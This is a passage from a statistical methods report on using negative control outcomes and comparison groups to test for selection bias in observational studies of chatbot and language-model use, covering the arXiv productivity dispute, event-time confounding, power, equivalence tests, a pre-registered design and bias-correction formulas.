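Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public records and replaced the detector with triggers that carry no information about language models. These triggers are negative control exposures. The estimates are averages over the months after adoption, given in logarithms with the equivalent percentage rise beside them.

| What sets the adoption date | Average estimate | Apparent rise in output |
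|---|---|---|
| Language-model detector (the replication) | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| A random flag | 0.30 | 35% |
| The detector, applied to January 2020 to June 2022 | 0.11 | 12% |

The estimated effect of using the word "data" in an abstract on productivity matches the estimate for language models, even though using the word does not make anyone more productive. The 2020–2022 figure is lower because the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT existed, and a lower flag rate means a smaller error.

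The random flags gave 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44 at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The formula's predictions of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 are too low each time. One likely reason is that real output is more clustered in time than a Poisson distribution assumes. Authors who post three papers in one month and none for the next five have especially few papers in the months before a first flag.

A revised version, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026), appeared in PNAS in August 2026. It added a placebo test that reversed the detector, counting authors as having "adopted" a language model when they posted an abstract that looked human. Their output also rose after that date.

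### The reply

The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* eight days before the PNAS version came out. They acknowledged the timing error but denied that it explains their result.

They argued first that a placebo triggered by output can capture a real effect. If language models lead some authors to post more papers, those authors will also use the word "data" in more abstracts and receive more random flags. The placebo group will then include many real adopters, and the placebo estimate will include some of the true rise, so the two estimates can match even when the effect is real. They found 1.3 to 1.5 times as many detected adopters among the placebo adopters as chance would produce, even among authors with similar output before ChatGPT.

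The logic is right, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. An author whose output rose after 2022 for any reason, such as a new grant, would be more likely to trigger both the detector and the placebo. The team compared authors with similar output in 2020 and 2021, which does not control for later changes. This objection does not apply to the 2020–2022 placebo, because there were no ChatGPT users to pick up, and that placebo still gave 0.11.

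Second, they argued that a fair placebo must flag papers as often as the detector does. The detector flagged 14.7% of papers, so they flagged papers at random at that rate. The detector's estimate exceeded the estimate from these random flags by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169). With a stricter threshold, which flagged 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183 (0.121 to 0.244). If the random flags also include some real adopters, these figures understate the remaining association.

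Equal average flag rates don't guarantee equal timing errors, however, because language-model use is concentrated among particular authors. Suppose half of authors use a model for 29.4% of their papers, the other half never do, and the models have no effect on output. The average flag rate is 14.7%, but the error among flagged authors is −log(1 − 0.294) = 0.35, more than twice the 0.159 that the formula gives for random flags at the average rate. The detector would therefore produce a larger estimate than the placebo even without a real effect. Kusumegi and colleagues partly addressed this by also matching the random flags to the height of the spike in month 0, which tends to be taller when flag rates among adopters are higher. The excess over the placebo fell to 0.10, and to 0.13 at the stricter threshold.

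They also tried four designs in which a quiet month before the first flag should not produce a false rise, and repeated each on data from before ChatGPT's release.

| Design | Result | Same design before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors flagged in 2023: output in early 2024 against early 2022 | +17.3% | −0.9% |
| Newly flagged authors against authors with equal output that month and no flag so far | +0.068 (about 7%) | No significant difference in any month |
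| Output against the average detector score of the author's papers in the previous quarter | +0.103 | −0.086 (p = 0.14) |
| Authors dated by the highest-scoring 0.2% of papers against those dated by the lowest-scoring 0.2% | 15.3% gap | None, or negative |

The before-and-after comparison has no comparison group, so anything that raised output between 2022 and 2024 contributed to the 17.3%. The rules for flagging high-scoring and low-scoring papers flag equally many, so comparing them shows that the detector's score carries some information about output. This result doesn't conflict with the reversed placebo in PNAS, which gave a large estimate because it flagged more than half of all papers. But the 15.3% gap appears when the rules flag one paper in 500 and shrinks as they flag more, so it is a poor guide to the average adopter.

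The comparison with authors who have no flagged paper so far is the most useful of the four. Some of them will have one later, so their output also recovers from a quiet month, and the error cancels. A real effect would also raise their output once they adopt a language model, which would shrink the estimate. The team therefore calls 0.068 a lower bound. That holds only for the timing error, because a scientist may take up a language model at the start of a productive year, which would inflate the estimate.

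### What survives

Renault and colleagues established that the original event study cannot show that language models raise output, because it would have found a rise whether or not they do. They say language models may well have an effect. The 36.2% should no longer count as an estimate of that effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues showed that some association probably remains. They describe the timing error as "small relative to the measured association", but their own figures do not support this. Interpolating between the random-flag results for 10% and 20% gives a placebo estimate of about 0.23 at a flag rate of 14.7%, roughly two-thirds of the 0.36 in the replication. Subtracting that estimate leaves about 0.13, close to the excess in the reply. Subtracting only the 0.159 from the formula leaves 0.20. Most of these results are consistent with an association between 7% and 22%.

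The four extra designs give consistent results, but they share a detector and largely the same authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent studies would provide. None of them addresses why people adopt language models, and the reply makes no causal claim.

A study that uses calendar dates avoids the timing error. Contaldi (2026) counted monthly arXiv submissions without trying to detect machine-written text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about the archive's historical rate, and the spread of conversational chatbots left no visible trace. If adopters would otherwise have written a fifth of these papers, a 36% rise in their output would have added about 7% to the total, which should have been noticeable. A 10% rise would have added 2%, which would be hard to detect because monthly counts typically differ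 from their trend by about 5%. The comparison is loose because authors can also raise their own counts by joining more teams, which adds nothing to the total number of papers.

From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions without a computer science listing ran 17% above trend, and mathematics submissions in September were double those of a year earlier. Contaldi links this growth to the release in late 2025 of AI agents that can work through long tasks alone. In mathematics, 67% of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, which a study of established authors would mostly miss. Experimental particle physics, where papers report measurements by large collaborations, showed no such break from trend. The data behind the original dispute end in mid-2024, so they provide little evidence about these newer tools. Contaldi infers the agents' effect from the timing of the growth,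 so any other change that reached the same fields in early 2026 would look the same.

### Dating adoption from chatbot logs

In the studies of vaccines, statins and wellness programmes, a failed negative control suggested that people who took up the treatment or programme differed from those who did not. No author chose the random flags, but they also failed, because of the rule that set the date. A researcher cannot tell from a failed placebo test alone which explanation applies.

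Chatbot researchers face this problem whenever they treat a person's first recorded visit as the start of use. Suppose everyone has the same temperament and has a bad week one week in five, at random, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. People open the chatbot with a probability of 50% in a bad week and 10% in a good week.

- In the week before first use, 12% of people are having a bad week, because people in a bad week would often have opened the chatbot already.
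- In the week of first use, 56% are.
- In any later week, 20% are, the true average.

A researcher who compares later weeks with the week before first use will conclude that the chatbot left people worse off, while one who compares them with the week of first use will conclude that it helped people a great deal.

Earlier wellbeing would not reveal the bias, although it is otherwise one of the best negative control outcomes for this kind of study. People who did not open the chatbot during the study are also selected for having few bad weeks, with 12% having one in any given week. Future users and non-users would look identical before first use, and an 8-point gap would appear afterwards. Keeping later starters in the comparison group, as in the reply's second design, would remove the gap.

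The same thing happens over minutes. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026) used browsing records from a commercial panel to study whether people search Google more after a chatbot answers them. Someone planning a trip may open three hotel pages, ask a chatbot about neighbourhoods and then run three searches, most of which they would have run anyway. For comparison, Iannelli's team picked moments when the same people had been browsing in a similar way but had received no answer. Searches also rose after these moments, by 76% as much as after a chatbot's answer (interval 64% to 88%). The usual remedy, matching people to others with similar activity over 30 days, did not remove the bias, which came from what people were doing in that half hour.

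The figure applies to the 4.5% of answers that followed recent browsing. When Iannelli compared those answers with moments of closely matching recent activity, the increase fell from 2.87 searches an hour to 0.79, and the inert moments showed almost no increase. But the placebo tests were too imprecise to confirm that the matched comparison was fair. In simulations with a true effect of zero, ordinary tests remained inconclusive even when the matching was badly wrong.

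More complete logs would not solve this problem, for the same reason that a perfect detector would not have fixed the preprint study. Renault and colleagues recommend observing adoption directly or using changes in access that users did not choose, such as a staged rollout or differences in exposure that predate the tool.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used the last of these methods on browsing records from more than 200,000 US households. They scored each household by the share of its 2021 browsing on sites whose functions a chatbot could replace, and used the score as an instrumental variable for later ChatGPT adoption. The score predates ChatGPT, so a busy or unhappy week in 2023 could not have affected it. They estimated that adoption raised leisure browsing on home computers by about 150 log points, to roughly 4.5 times its level without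 adoption, and left time on productive tasks unchanged.

This method magnifies small differences between households. A household one SD higher on the score was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Dividing by 0.025 multiplies any difference by 40, so the estimate rests on leisure browsing having grown by about 4% more per SD of the score. Blank and colleagues adjusted for demographics, region and the broad mix of browsing, but a slightly different trend among households that already used the web for study or job hunting could produce much of that 4% even if ChatGPT had no effect.

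## Choosing negative control outcomes for a chatbot study

Each negative control outcome in the earlier cases responded to one kind of difference between people and hardly at all to others.

| Case | Control outcome | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine, Seattle | Deaths before the season | Frailty among the unvaccinated | Illness that began during the season |
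| Statins, British Columbia | Car and workplace accidents | General carefulness | Illness too severe for driving or working |
| Wellness programme, Illinois | Past medical spending, races and gym visits | Existing health and habits | A new intention to exercise or resign |
| GitHub Copilot, Microsoft | Colleagues' pull requests | Deadlines that a whole team shares | One engineer's good week |

The Seattle and Illinois controls were the strongest, because they dated from before the exposure could affect them and closely resembled the main outcomes. Chatbots seem to attract both prosperous and distressed people, and no single control in the table would detect both groups well. Researchers therefore need to list the differences they suspect and find a control for each.

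### Could the chatbot change the control?

Chatbot use could affect vaccination, diet and dental visits, because people now ask chatbots about all of them. That makes them doubtful negative controls for a study of mood, even though they vary with how careful people are about their health. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of adults, or two-thirds of those users, used them for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 22% to learn about treatments. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that the share of adults using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in two years.

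Care-seeking is a poor negative control outcome because some people act on the health advice they get from chatbots. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that about 14 million US adults had skipped a visit to a health care provider after using AI. That is about one in five of the estimated 66 million who had used AI for health advice by the end of 2025 (West Health, 2026). The chatbot's effect on care-seeking could easily hide selection. Suppose chatbot users are more health-conscious than other people, so that without chatbots, 5 more in every 100 would see a dentist this year than among non-users. If chatbots lead 5 in every 100 users to skip the dentist, users and non-users will visit at the same rate, and the control will show no gap.

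Chatbots also advise people on budgets, meals, exercise and sleep. The table ranks possible controls from the least to the most likely to change with chatbot use, and rates how strongly each depends on three traits that may differ between users and non-users. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how strongly the controls depend on these traits among chatbot users.

| Control outcome | How chatbot use could change it | Health-consciousness | Wealth | Distress |
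|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score recorded before November 2022 | It could not | Low | Medium | High |
| Earnings in 2021, from tax records | It could not | Low | High | Medium |
| Counselling before November 2022, from memory | Only if present mood colours memory | Medium | Medium | High |
| Dental check-ups in 2019, from memory | Only if present mood colours memory | High | High | Medium |
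| Appendix removal in the past year | Hardly at all | Low | Low | Low |
| Road accident injury in the past year | Tiredness after late-night conversations | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Influenza vaccination this winter | Advice about vaccines | High | Medium | Low |
| Dental visit this year | Advice about symptoms and costs | High | High | Medium |
| Savings this year | Budgeting advice | Low | High | Medium |
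| Diet and exercise this month | Meal plans and coaching | High | Medium | High |
| Sleep this week | Late-night conversations | Medium | Low | High |

Current measures that respond strongly to distress mostly make poor negative controls, because whatever reflects a person's mood can usually change with chatbot use too. Measuring the same things for the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 solves this problem. Studies of companion apps need an earlier cut-off, since Replika launched in 2017.

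The wealth column also depends on why people use chatbots. Daily users in the American depression survey were richer than other people. But in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five people who had used AI for health information gave affordability or access to care as a major reason, and the share was larger among young and lower-income people. A wealth-related control could therefore favour users in a study of general use and non-users in a study of health questions. Researchers should predict the direction of the association separately for each purpose.

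### Outcomes from before adoption

Danish records show how informative an earlier outcome can be. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly official records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including teaching, journalism and software development.

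Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than workers in the same occupation who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both comparisons adjusted for age, gender and experience. Records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT, but a researcher with only a 2024 survey could have attributed them to chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings since ChatGPT's release, found no effect, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

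An earlier paper from the same project, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), shows why the negative control needs the same adjustments as the main outcome. ChatGPT users were younger and less experienced than non-users, which normally goes with lower pay. But after adjusting for users' shorter time in the job, the researchers found that they had earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT arrived. Without that adjustment, the two groups' earlier pay might have looked more similar.

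One measurement from before adoption may not be enough. Users' earnings in the 2026 study were already growing slightly faster than other workers' before ChatGPT arrived, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted this trend from some of their estimates. If users' pay had been growing one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, a chatbot with no effect would have appeared to raise it by two points after two years, even after correcting for the original gap in pay. Two or more measurements from before adoption would reveal this difference in growth.

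Earlier outcomes also provide no information about events after adoption became possible. Chatbot users in Denmark were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation by December 2024, a difference that appeared only after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard take the absence of an earlier gap as a sign of a real link, but accept that the link may run the other way, because people who have just changed occupation may find chatbots especially useful. Earlier records cannot distinguish between these explanations because both the moves and the adoption happened after ChatGPT's release.

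An earlier wellbeing score no longer works as a negative control once researchers have adjusted for it. If they match users to non-users with equal depression scores in January, the matching makes the January gap zero. They need a second score that they haven't adjusted for, perhaps from a year earlier. Even that score is a weaker test than it would be in an unadjusted comparison, because the two scores are correlated.

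### Does the control respond to the same traits?

A control outcome that dates from before ChatGPT meets the first condition, that the chatbot has no effect on it. The shared-confounder condition still needs evidence, and most published studies offer none. Qin, Steptoe and Fancourt (2026) looked for some in *Cultural Engagement and Hospital-Treated Mental Disorders in Older Adults*. They used hospital and death records to follow more than 8,000 people aged 50 or over in England for up to about 16 years. People who went to cinemas, museums, galleries, theatres or concerts at least every few months had a 29% lower rate of hospital-treated mental disorder than people who never went, after adjustment for wealth, education, smoking, isolation and other traits.

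Researchers studying cultural engagement and mental disorder chose eye disease, ear disease and traumatic brain injury as negative controls. Earlier research had linked these to social and economic conditions similar to those linked to mental disorder, and the researchers confirmed in their own data that much the same traits predicted both. None of the controls had a statistically significant association with cultural engagement, so they concluded that hidden social advantages were unlikely to explain the main result.

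Their estimates allow a stricter test of sensitivity. The table gives hazard ratios comparing people who went often with people who never went, before and after adjustment for the recorded traits.

| Outcome | Cases | Adjusted for age and sex only | Fully adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental disorder | 2,258 | 0.48 | 0.71 (0.62–0.82) |
| Eye disease | 2,259 | 0.91 | 1.00 (0.86–1.15) |
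| Ear disease | 92 | 0.58 | 0.81 (0.40–1.63) |
| Traumatic brain injury | 386 | 0.88 | 0.82 (0.59–1.13) |

Adjusting for the recorded traits moved the ratio for mental disorder from 0.48 to 0.71, a shift of 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. The same adjustment moved the ratio for eye disease by only 0.09, about a quarter as much. If unrecorded traits bias the two ratios in the same proportion, a bias large enough to produce the whole 0.71 for mental disorder would produce a ratio of about 0.92 for eye disease. That is within the interval for eye disease, so this control cannot rule out that the apparent mental health benefit comes entirely from selection.

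The estimate for ear disease moved by 0.33, almost as much as the one for mental disorder, which makes ear disease a more suitable control than brain injury. But there were only 92 cases of ear disease, and the interval is too wide to rule out much. The estimate for brain injury moved slightly in the wrong direction. Brain injury also has a possible causal path, because people with dementia fall more often, so preventing dementia could also prevent some head injuries.

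This calculation assumes that unrecorded traits behave like recorded ones, which may not be true, but it is still a useful check that a chatbot researcher could run in an afternoon. If adjusting for income, education and loneliness changes the depression gap a lot and the control gap very little, the control is probably too insensitive to be reassuring.

*The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* (Murray, Casey and colleagues, 2025) used a control with the opposite weakness. The data came from a survey of British children born around 2001. Parents reported how much television or video their child watched at age 3 and answered questions about hyperactivity and inattention at age 5. The control was prosocial behaviour at age 5, such as sharing toys and helping other children who are hurt.

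This control is probably sensitive to many of the relevant biases. Temperament, poverty and parents' mental health could affect both outcomes. The same parent also answered both sets of questions on the same questionnaire, so a parent who judges a child harshly on everything would produce a gap on both. The first condition, that television does not affect the control outcome, is harder to defend. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that time spent watching has little effect on kindness, though some programmes may encourage it. They call their control "somewhat ambiguous" because nobody fully understands how television affects prosocial behaviour.

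The table gives the gap between each group and children who watched for between one and three hours a day, in SD.

| Daily viewing at age 3 | ADHD symptoms | Prosocial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | −0.52 |
| More than three hours | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Children who watched no television had more ADHD symptoms and were less prosocial, which Murray and colleagues take as a sign of selection. For example, developmental problems may have kept some of these children from watching. With only about 147 such children, selection seems more likely than a large benefit from television. But if watching some television reduced hyperactivity, the calmer children might also share more and get better prosocial ratings, so the negative control would show a gap without any selection. The result for heavy viewers looks less confounded, since they had slightly more symptoms but no significant difference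 in prosocial ratings. However, a small positive effect of television on those ratings could have hidden the effect of a difficult home.

Researchers studying chatbot use and depression could easily choose negative control outcomes that depression itself affects. Satisfaction with the neighbourhood, trust in other people and optimism about the economy seem unrelated to chatbots, but a depressed person may rate all of them lower, so a chatbot that made someone depressed could change these answers too. Researchers should instead ask about facts, such as where somebody lived in 2021 or how often they saw a dentist in 2019. To keep the advantage of a shared questionnaire, they can ask for those facts on the same kind of scale as the depression questions.

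### Several controls and a better comparison group

A researcher who uses only one control may choose one that the bias does not affect. Nilforoshan, Reisler and colleagues (2026) used 49 controls in *Revised estimates of types and duration of long COVID symptoms*, a study of insurance claims from 245 million American patients. The controls included firearm injuries and birth defects recorded in adults, which a COVID-19 infection cannot cause.

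The researchers first compared people who had a COVID-19 diagnosis with people who had none, as many earlier studies had done. They weighted the second group to match the first on age, place, income and four years of medical history. Even so, 26 of the 49 controls (53.1%) showed a statistically significant false association of at least 10%. Infection appeared to raise the risk of injury from lightning, drowning, electrocution and similar causes by 76%.

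People usually get a test because they feel ill or are already seeing a doctor, so Nilforoshan and colleagues also compared people whose first laboratory test was positive with people whose first test was negative. In this comparison, only two of the 49 controls (4.1%) had a significant association, and both suggested that infection was slightly protective. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 49 independent controls, although the researchers acknowledge that there may also be a mild bias toward a protective effect.

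The main results changed just as much. Between one and two years after infection, 369 of 614 health outcomes were attributed to COVID-19 in the first comparison and none in the second. Both comparisons used the same claims data and weighting method, so the better comparison group removed bias that adjustment for medical history had left.

A short list of controls can easily miss bias. In the biased comparison, 23 of the 49 controls showed no sign of bias, so a researcher who picked one at random would have had a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong. That chance falls to about 10% with three controls and about 2% with five. These odds assume a dataset large enough to detect the differences, which few chatbot surveys have. They also assume varied controls, since ten measures of wealth would add little to one if the main bias came from loneliness.

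Testing more controls also raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent controls are all unbiased, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. One significant result out of ten is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the gap is large or several other controls show gaps in the same direction.

In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) chose their negative control outcomes partly to match how doctors find disease. They compared 399,615 patients who had a recorded stress diagnosis to the same number who did not. The stressed patients had 11.3 outpatient visits a year against 8.7, which gave doctors more chances to notice a rash. Eight of the 22 control outcomes were skin conditions or procedures, such as ingrowing nails and mole-like growths, that the extra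 visits would also bring to light. The average hazard ratio across the 22 was 1.02, a small upward shift.

Their list has two weaknesses that a chatbot study could avoid. First, the original plan included only two of the controls, appendix removal and age-related hearing loss, and the researchers added the other 20 after peer review. Researchers who already know the main result can be tempted to choose controls that support it. Second, one of the additions was raised blood sugar, which stress may well affect through hormones and eating. A single doubtful control matters less among 22, though, and researchers can use such a long list to adjust the estimate, as the next section explains.

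What group would do for chatbot users what people with negative tests did for COVID-19 patients? The negative tests worked because both groups had reached the same point, often for similar reasons, before the test result separated them. Chatbot researchers need a similar moment:

- For companion apps, the comparison could be people who joined a loneliness forum or contacted a befriending service in the same month.
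- For health questions, it could be people who typed the same symptom into a search engine.
- For work, it could be staff who asked for a chatbot licence and are still waiting for one.

The staff on the waiting list are the closest match, because they wanted access to the chatbot at the same time. The forum members are lonely too, but the forum may help them, so comparing them with companion users shows only which option helps more. People with negative COVID-19 tests had a similar drawback as a comparison group, because many had another illness with lasting effects. Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that this may have hidden some of the harm from COVID-19.

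People in the comparison group may also start using chatbots later. About 20% of the people who had tested negative tested positive within two years. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% were using one. The questions differed slightly, but at least a quarter of 2024's non-users had probably started by June 2026. A study that lasts a year or more has to record when people start.

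An employer's policy offers another comparison that doesn't depend on the worker's own choice. In the Danish study, firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences within an occupation in whether firms encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard still found no effect on earnings when they relied on these differences alone. A wellbeing researcher could compare workers whose employers encourage chatbots with workers in the same occupation whose employers don't. But the firms that encouraged chatbots were somewhat younger and more productive, and may also be better places to work.

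Researchers can choose among these groups by running every negative control on each one before they look at depression scores, then picking the group with the smallest gaps across the whole list. If they chose after seeing the main result, they could pick the group that gave the answer they wanted.

### How large a gap can the study detect?

Nilforoshan and colleagues had enough patients to study lightning injuries, but chatbot surveys are far smaller. With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the gap between their averages, in SD, is about the square root of (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If 15% of 3,109 respondents are frequent users, as in the American follow-up study of depression, the groups contain about 466 and 2,643 people:

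√(1/466 + 1/2,643) ≈ 0.050 SD

A survey has an 80% chance of finding a gap at the usual 5% significance level if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. A true gap of 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, has a 50% chance of being found, and another 0.84 raises the chance to 80%. The standard error here is 0.050 SD, so the smallest gap that the survey would reliably detect is about 0.14 SD. A true gap of 0.10 SD would be significant only about half the time, and a gap of 0.05 SD about one time in six.

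For a yes-or-no control, such as whether someone saw a dentist in 2019, the same survey would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 percentage points or more if 60% of people said yes. Survey weights and clustered samples increase the smallest detectable gap. If weighting halved the effective sample, that gap would rise from 0.14 to 0.20 SD.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that researchers often ignore the power of negative control tests, and that no finite sample can prove that a control gap is exactly zero. Researchers can, however, use an equivalence test to show that the gap is small. They choose a margin, the largest gap they would treat as unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the control gap and declare the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two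 one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each of these limits.

Suppose the margin is 0.10 SD and the estimated gap is 0.03 SD. With a standard error of 0.05, the 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.11. It extends past the margin, so the check is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.06, so the groups are equivalent by this standard. In both cases, the gap is not significantly different from zero on an ordinary test.

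The margin should depend on how much bias would matter for the main outcome. In the algebra from the start of the report, a hidden trait that creates a bias of ga on wellbeing creates a gap of da on the control. The margin is therefore the largest acceptable bias on wellbeing multiplied by d/g, the control's sensitivity to the trait relative to wellbeing's. The January survey found a gap in depressive symptoms of about 0.16 SD. To rule out selection as the source of half of that gap, researchers would set the largest acceptable bias at 0.08 SD. The margin would then be 0.08 SD if the control responds to the trait as strongly as depression does, or 0.04 SD if it responds half as strongly.

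The next table gives the number of respondents needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero and 15% of people are frequent users.

| Margin (SD) | Respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 6,700 |
| 0.08 | 10,500 |
| 0.05 | 26,900 |
| 0.04 | 42,000 |

A control that is half as sensitive needs a sample four times as large. An equivalence test on the 3,109 people who completed the follow-up could have ruled out only differences larger than about 0.15 SD, which is nearly the size of the whole January gap. The same test on the January survey, which had 2,152 daily users among 20,847 respondents, could have ruled out differences larger than about 0.07 SD, before allowing for weights.

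In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) warn that a bigger sample does not help researchers who overestimate how sensitive their control is. They studied simulated users, which are language models instructed to answer as, say, a 30-year-old man. They gave identical simulated users one of two conversations, in which another AI system praised or criticised a book, and then asked for their race, political party and citizenship. A real person's race and citizenship would not depend on the conversation, but for many of the models, the simulated users' answers to such questions did. The two conversations had in effect produced different people.

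For some models, however, these demographic answers hardly changed, even though the conversation's estimated effect on wanting to read the book kept shifting as the researchers fixed more of the simulated user's traits. The demographic controls had understated the bias. Lin and colleagues add that the intervention itself may change the answers to more targeted questions. Whether someone has heard of a book before, for instance, is more closely related to their reading than their citizenship is, but a conversation about the book could change their answer.

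### A pre-registered design

Pre-registration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. A study of whether regular personal conversations with a chatbot change depressive symptoms could pre-register the following steps.

1. **Sample.** The researchers use a survey panel that recorded depression scores in 2021, and enrol adults who do not yet have personal conversations with a chatbot. They survey everyone monthly for 18 months. A person becomes a starter in the first month in which they report such conversations at least weekly.

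2. **Main comparison.** They compare each starter's depression score six months later with those of people who had not started by the same month, including people who start afterwards. They adjust for age, sex, education, employment and the depression score at enrolment. A second comparison uses people who took up another source of support that month, such as a forum or a club.

3. **Controls.** They register each control with the bias that it should reveal and the direction in which it should move:

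| Control outcome | Suspected bias | Expected gap if the bias is present |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score in 2021 | Long-standing distress | Starters score higher |
| Depression score in the month before starting | Recent distress | Starters score higher |
| Earnings in 2021, from tax records | Prosperity | Starters earned more |
| Dental check-ups in 2019 | Health-consciousness | Starters had more |

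4. **Size.** They aim to detect an effect of 0.10 SD and set the margin for every control at 0.05 SD. If 15% of members start, this takes about 27,000 people who remain in the study, of whom about 4,000 are starters. The margin assumes that each control is as sensitive as depression to the bias it targets. The researchers check this by measuring how far the recorded traits shift each control. For a less sensitive control, they register a narrower margin and recruit more people.

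5. **Order of work.** They analyse the controls while the six-month depression scores remain locked. Curman and colleagues used a similar safeguard, a "design freeze", after checking that their study was feasible and before running the main analysis.

6. **Decision rules.** If every control's 90% interval lies within its margin in the main comparison, they report the depression result as an estimate of the chatbot's effect, with the remaining bias that the margins allow. If any interval lies wholly outside, they turn to the second comparison, and if that fails too, they report only an association. An interval that crosses the margin counts as inconclusive, and they say so beside the main result.

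These four controls could still miss a crisis that began after the last monthly survey. The survey should ask for the dates of bereavements, breakups and job losses so researchers can repeat the analysis without people whose crisis came just before they started using the chatbot.

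## How far a negative control outcome can correct an estimate

A researcher who finds a gap on a negative control can either report the main result as only an association or try to remove the bias from the estimate. The methods for removing bias differ mainly in how they assume the bias on the control relates to the bias on wellbeing, and in how wrong their estimates are when that assumption is false.

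### Subtracting the control gap

The simplest correction multiplies the control gap by a factor k and subtracts the result:

corrected effect = wellbeing gap − k × control gap

When both outcomes are measured in standard deviations, k is the hidden trait's influence on wellbeing divided by its influence on the negative control outcome. This is the ratio g/d from the algebra at the start of the report.

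Daily AI users in the January depression survey scored 1.08 points (about 0.16 SD) higher on depressive symptoms than people who never used AI. Suppose the survey had also asked how many counselling sessions people had before November 2022, and daily users reported 0.10 SD more than never-users. The table applies the formula to these two gaps.

| k | Corrected gap in symptoms (SD) | 95% interval |
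|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |

The intervals assume a standard error of 0.024 SD for the control gap and independent errors in the two gaps. They widen as k rises, because k also multiplies any error in the control gap.

The two gaps don't show which row is right. The apparent harm disappears at k = 1.6, so anyone who thinks that AI use caused it has to argue that k is lower. That would be difficult with counselling as the control, because many distressed people never see a counsellor, so distress probably affects the symptom score much more strongly than it affects the number of sessions.

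Difference-in-differences, the method used in the Reddit study of Replika users, is the same formula with k = 1 and the earlier value of the outcome as the control. Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016) showed in *On Negative Outcome Control of Unobserved Confounding as a Generalization of Difference-in-Differences* that the two methods rest on the same assumption, additive equi-confounding, which means that selection creates a gap of the same size, in the same units, in both outcomes. This is believable for two PHQ-9 scores a year apart, but it makes no sense for symptoms and counselling sessions, which have no common unit.

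Sofer and colleagues therefore proposed a version that uses ranks. In the example, if both measures follow bell curves, the typical daily user has had more counselling than 54% of people who never use AI. Researchers assume that without AI this person would also have had more symptoms than 54% of them, and count only the symptoms above that level as the effect. Sofer and colleagues applied the method to air pollution and inflammation in the blood, with body mass index as the control.

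Using ranks puts both outcomes on the same scale but doesn't determine k. If both outcomes follow a bell curve, the 54th percentile is 0.10 SD above the average for each, so the rank method gives the same answer as k = 1 in the table. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also simulated cases with two hidden traits, and in some of them plain subtraction happened to be right while the rank method was considerably biased.

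With two traits, there may be no usable k. In the earlier example where prosperity and loneliness cancelled out on the control, the control gap was 0 but the bias on wellbeing was −0.16 SD, so no value of k could convert the gap into the bias.

Researchers can also measure the same outcome in a group of people whom the exposure cannot affect. In *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies*, Ye, Chen and Zhang (2022) subtract the gap found in such a group. They cite a study of whether minimum wages and tax credits for low earners reduce deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. That study used college graduates as the group because few of them earn the minimum wage or qualify for the credit.

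A researcher could compare the wellbeing of office staff at firms that encourage chatbot use with that of office staff at other firms, then make the same comparison for drivers and cleaners, who have little use for a chatbot at work. If wellbeing were 0.12 SD higher among office staff at the encouraging firms and 0.05 SD higher among their drivers and cleaners, the corrected effect would be 0.07 SD. Both gaps are differences in wellbeing, so they are in the same units and one can be subtracted from the other. The correction would still fail if firms that encourage chatbot use treat their office staff especially well compared with their drivers and cleaners.

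### Reporting a range of answers

Because nobody can observe k, Rohde and Hazlett recommend arguing for a range of values and reporting every corrected estimate within it. They also allow for an imperfect control, meaning one that the exposure affects a little:

corrected effect = wellbeing gap − k × (control gap − effect of the chatbot on the control)

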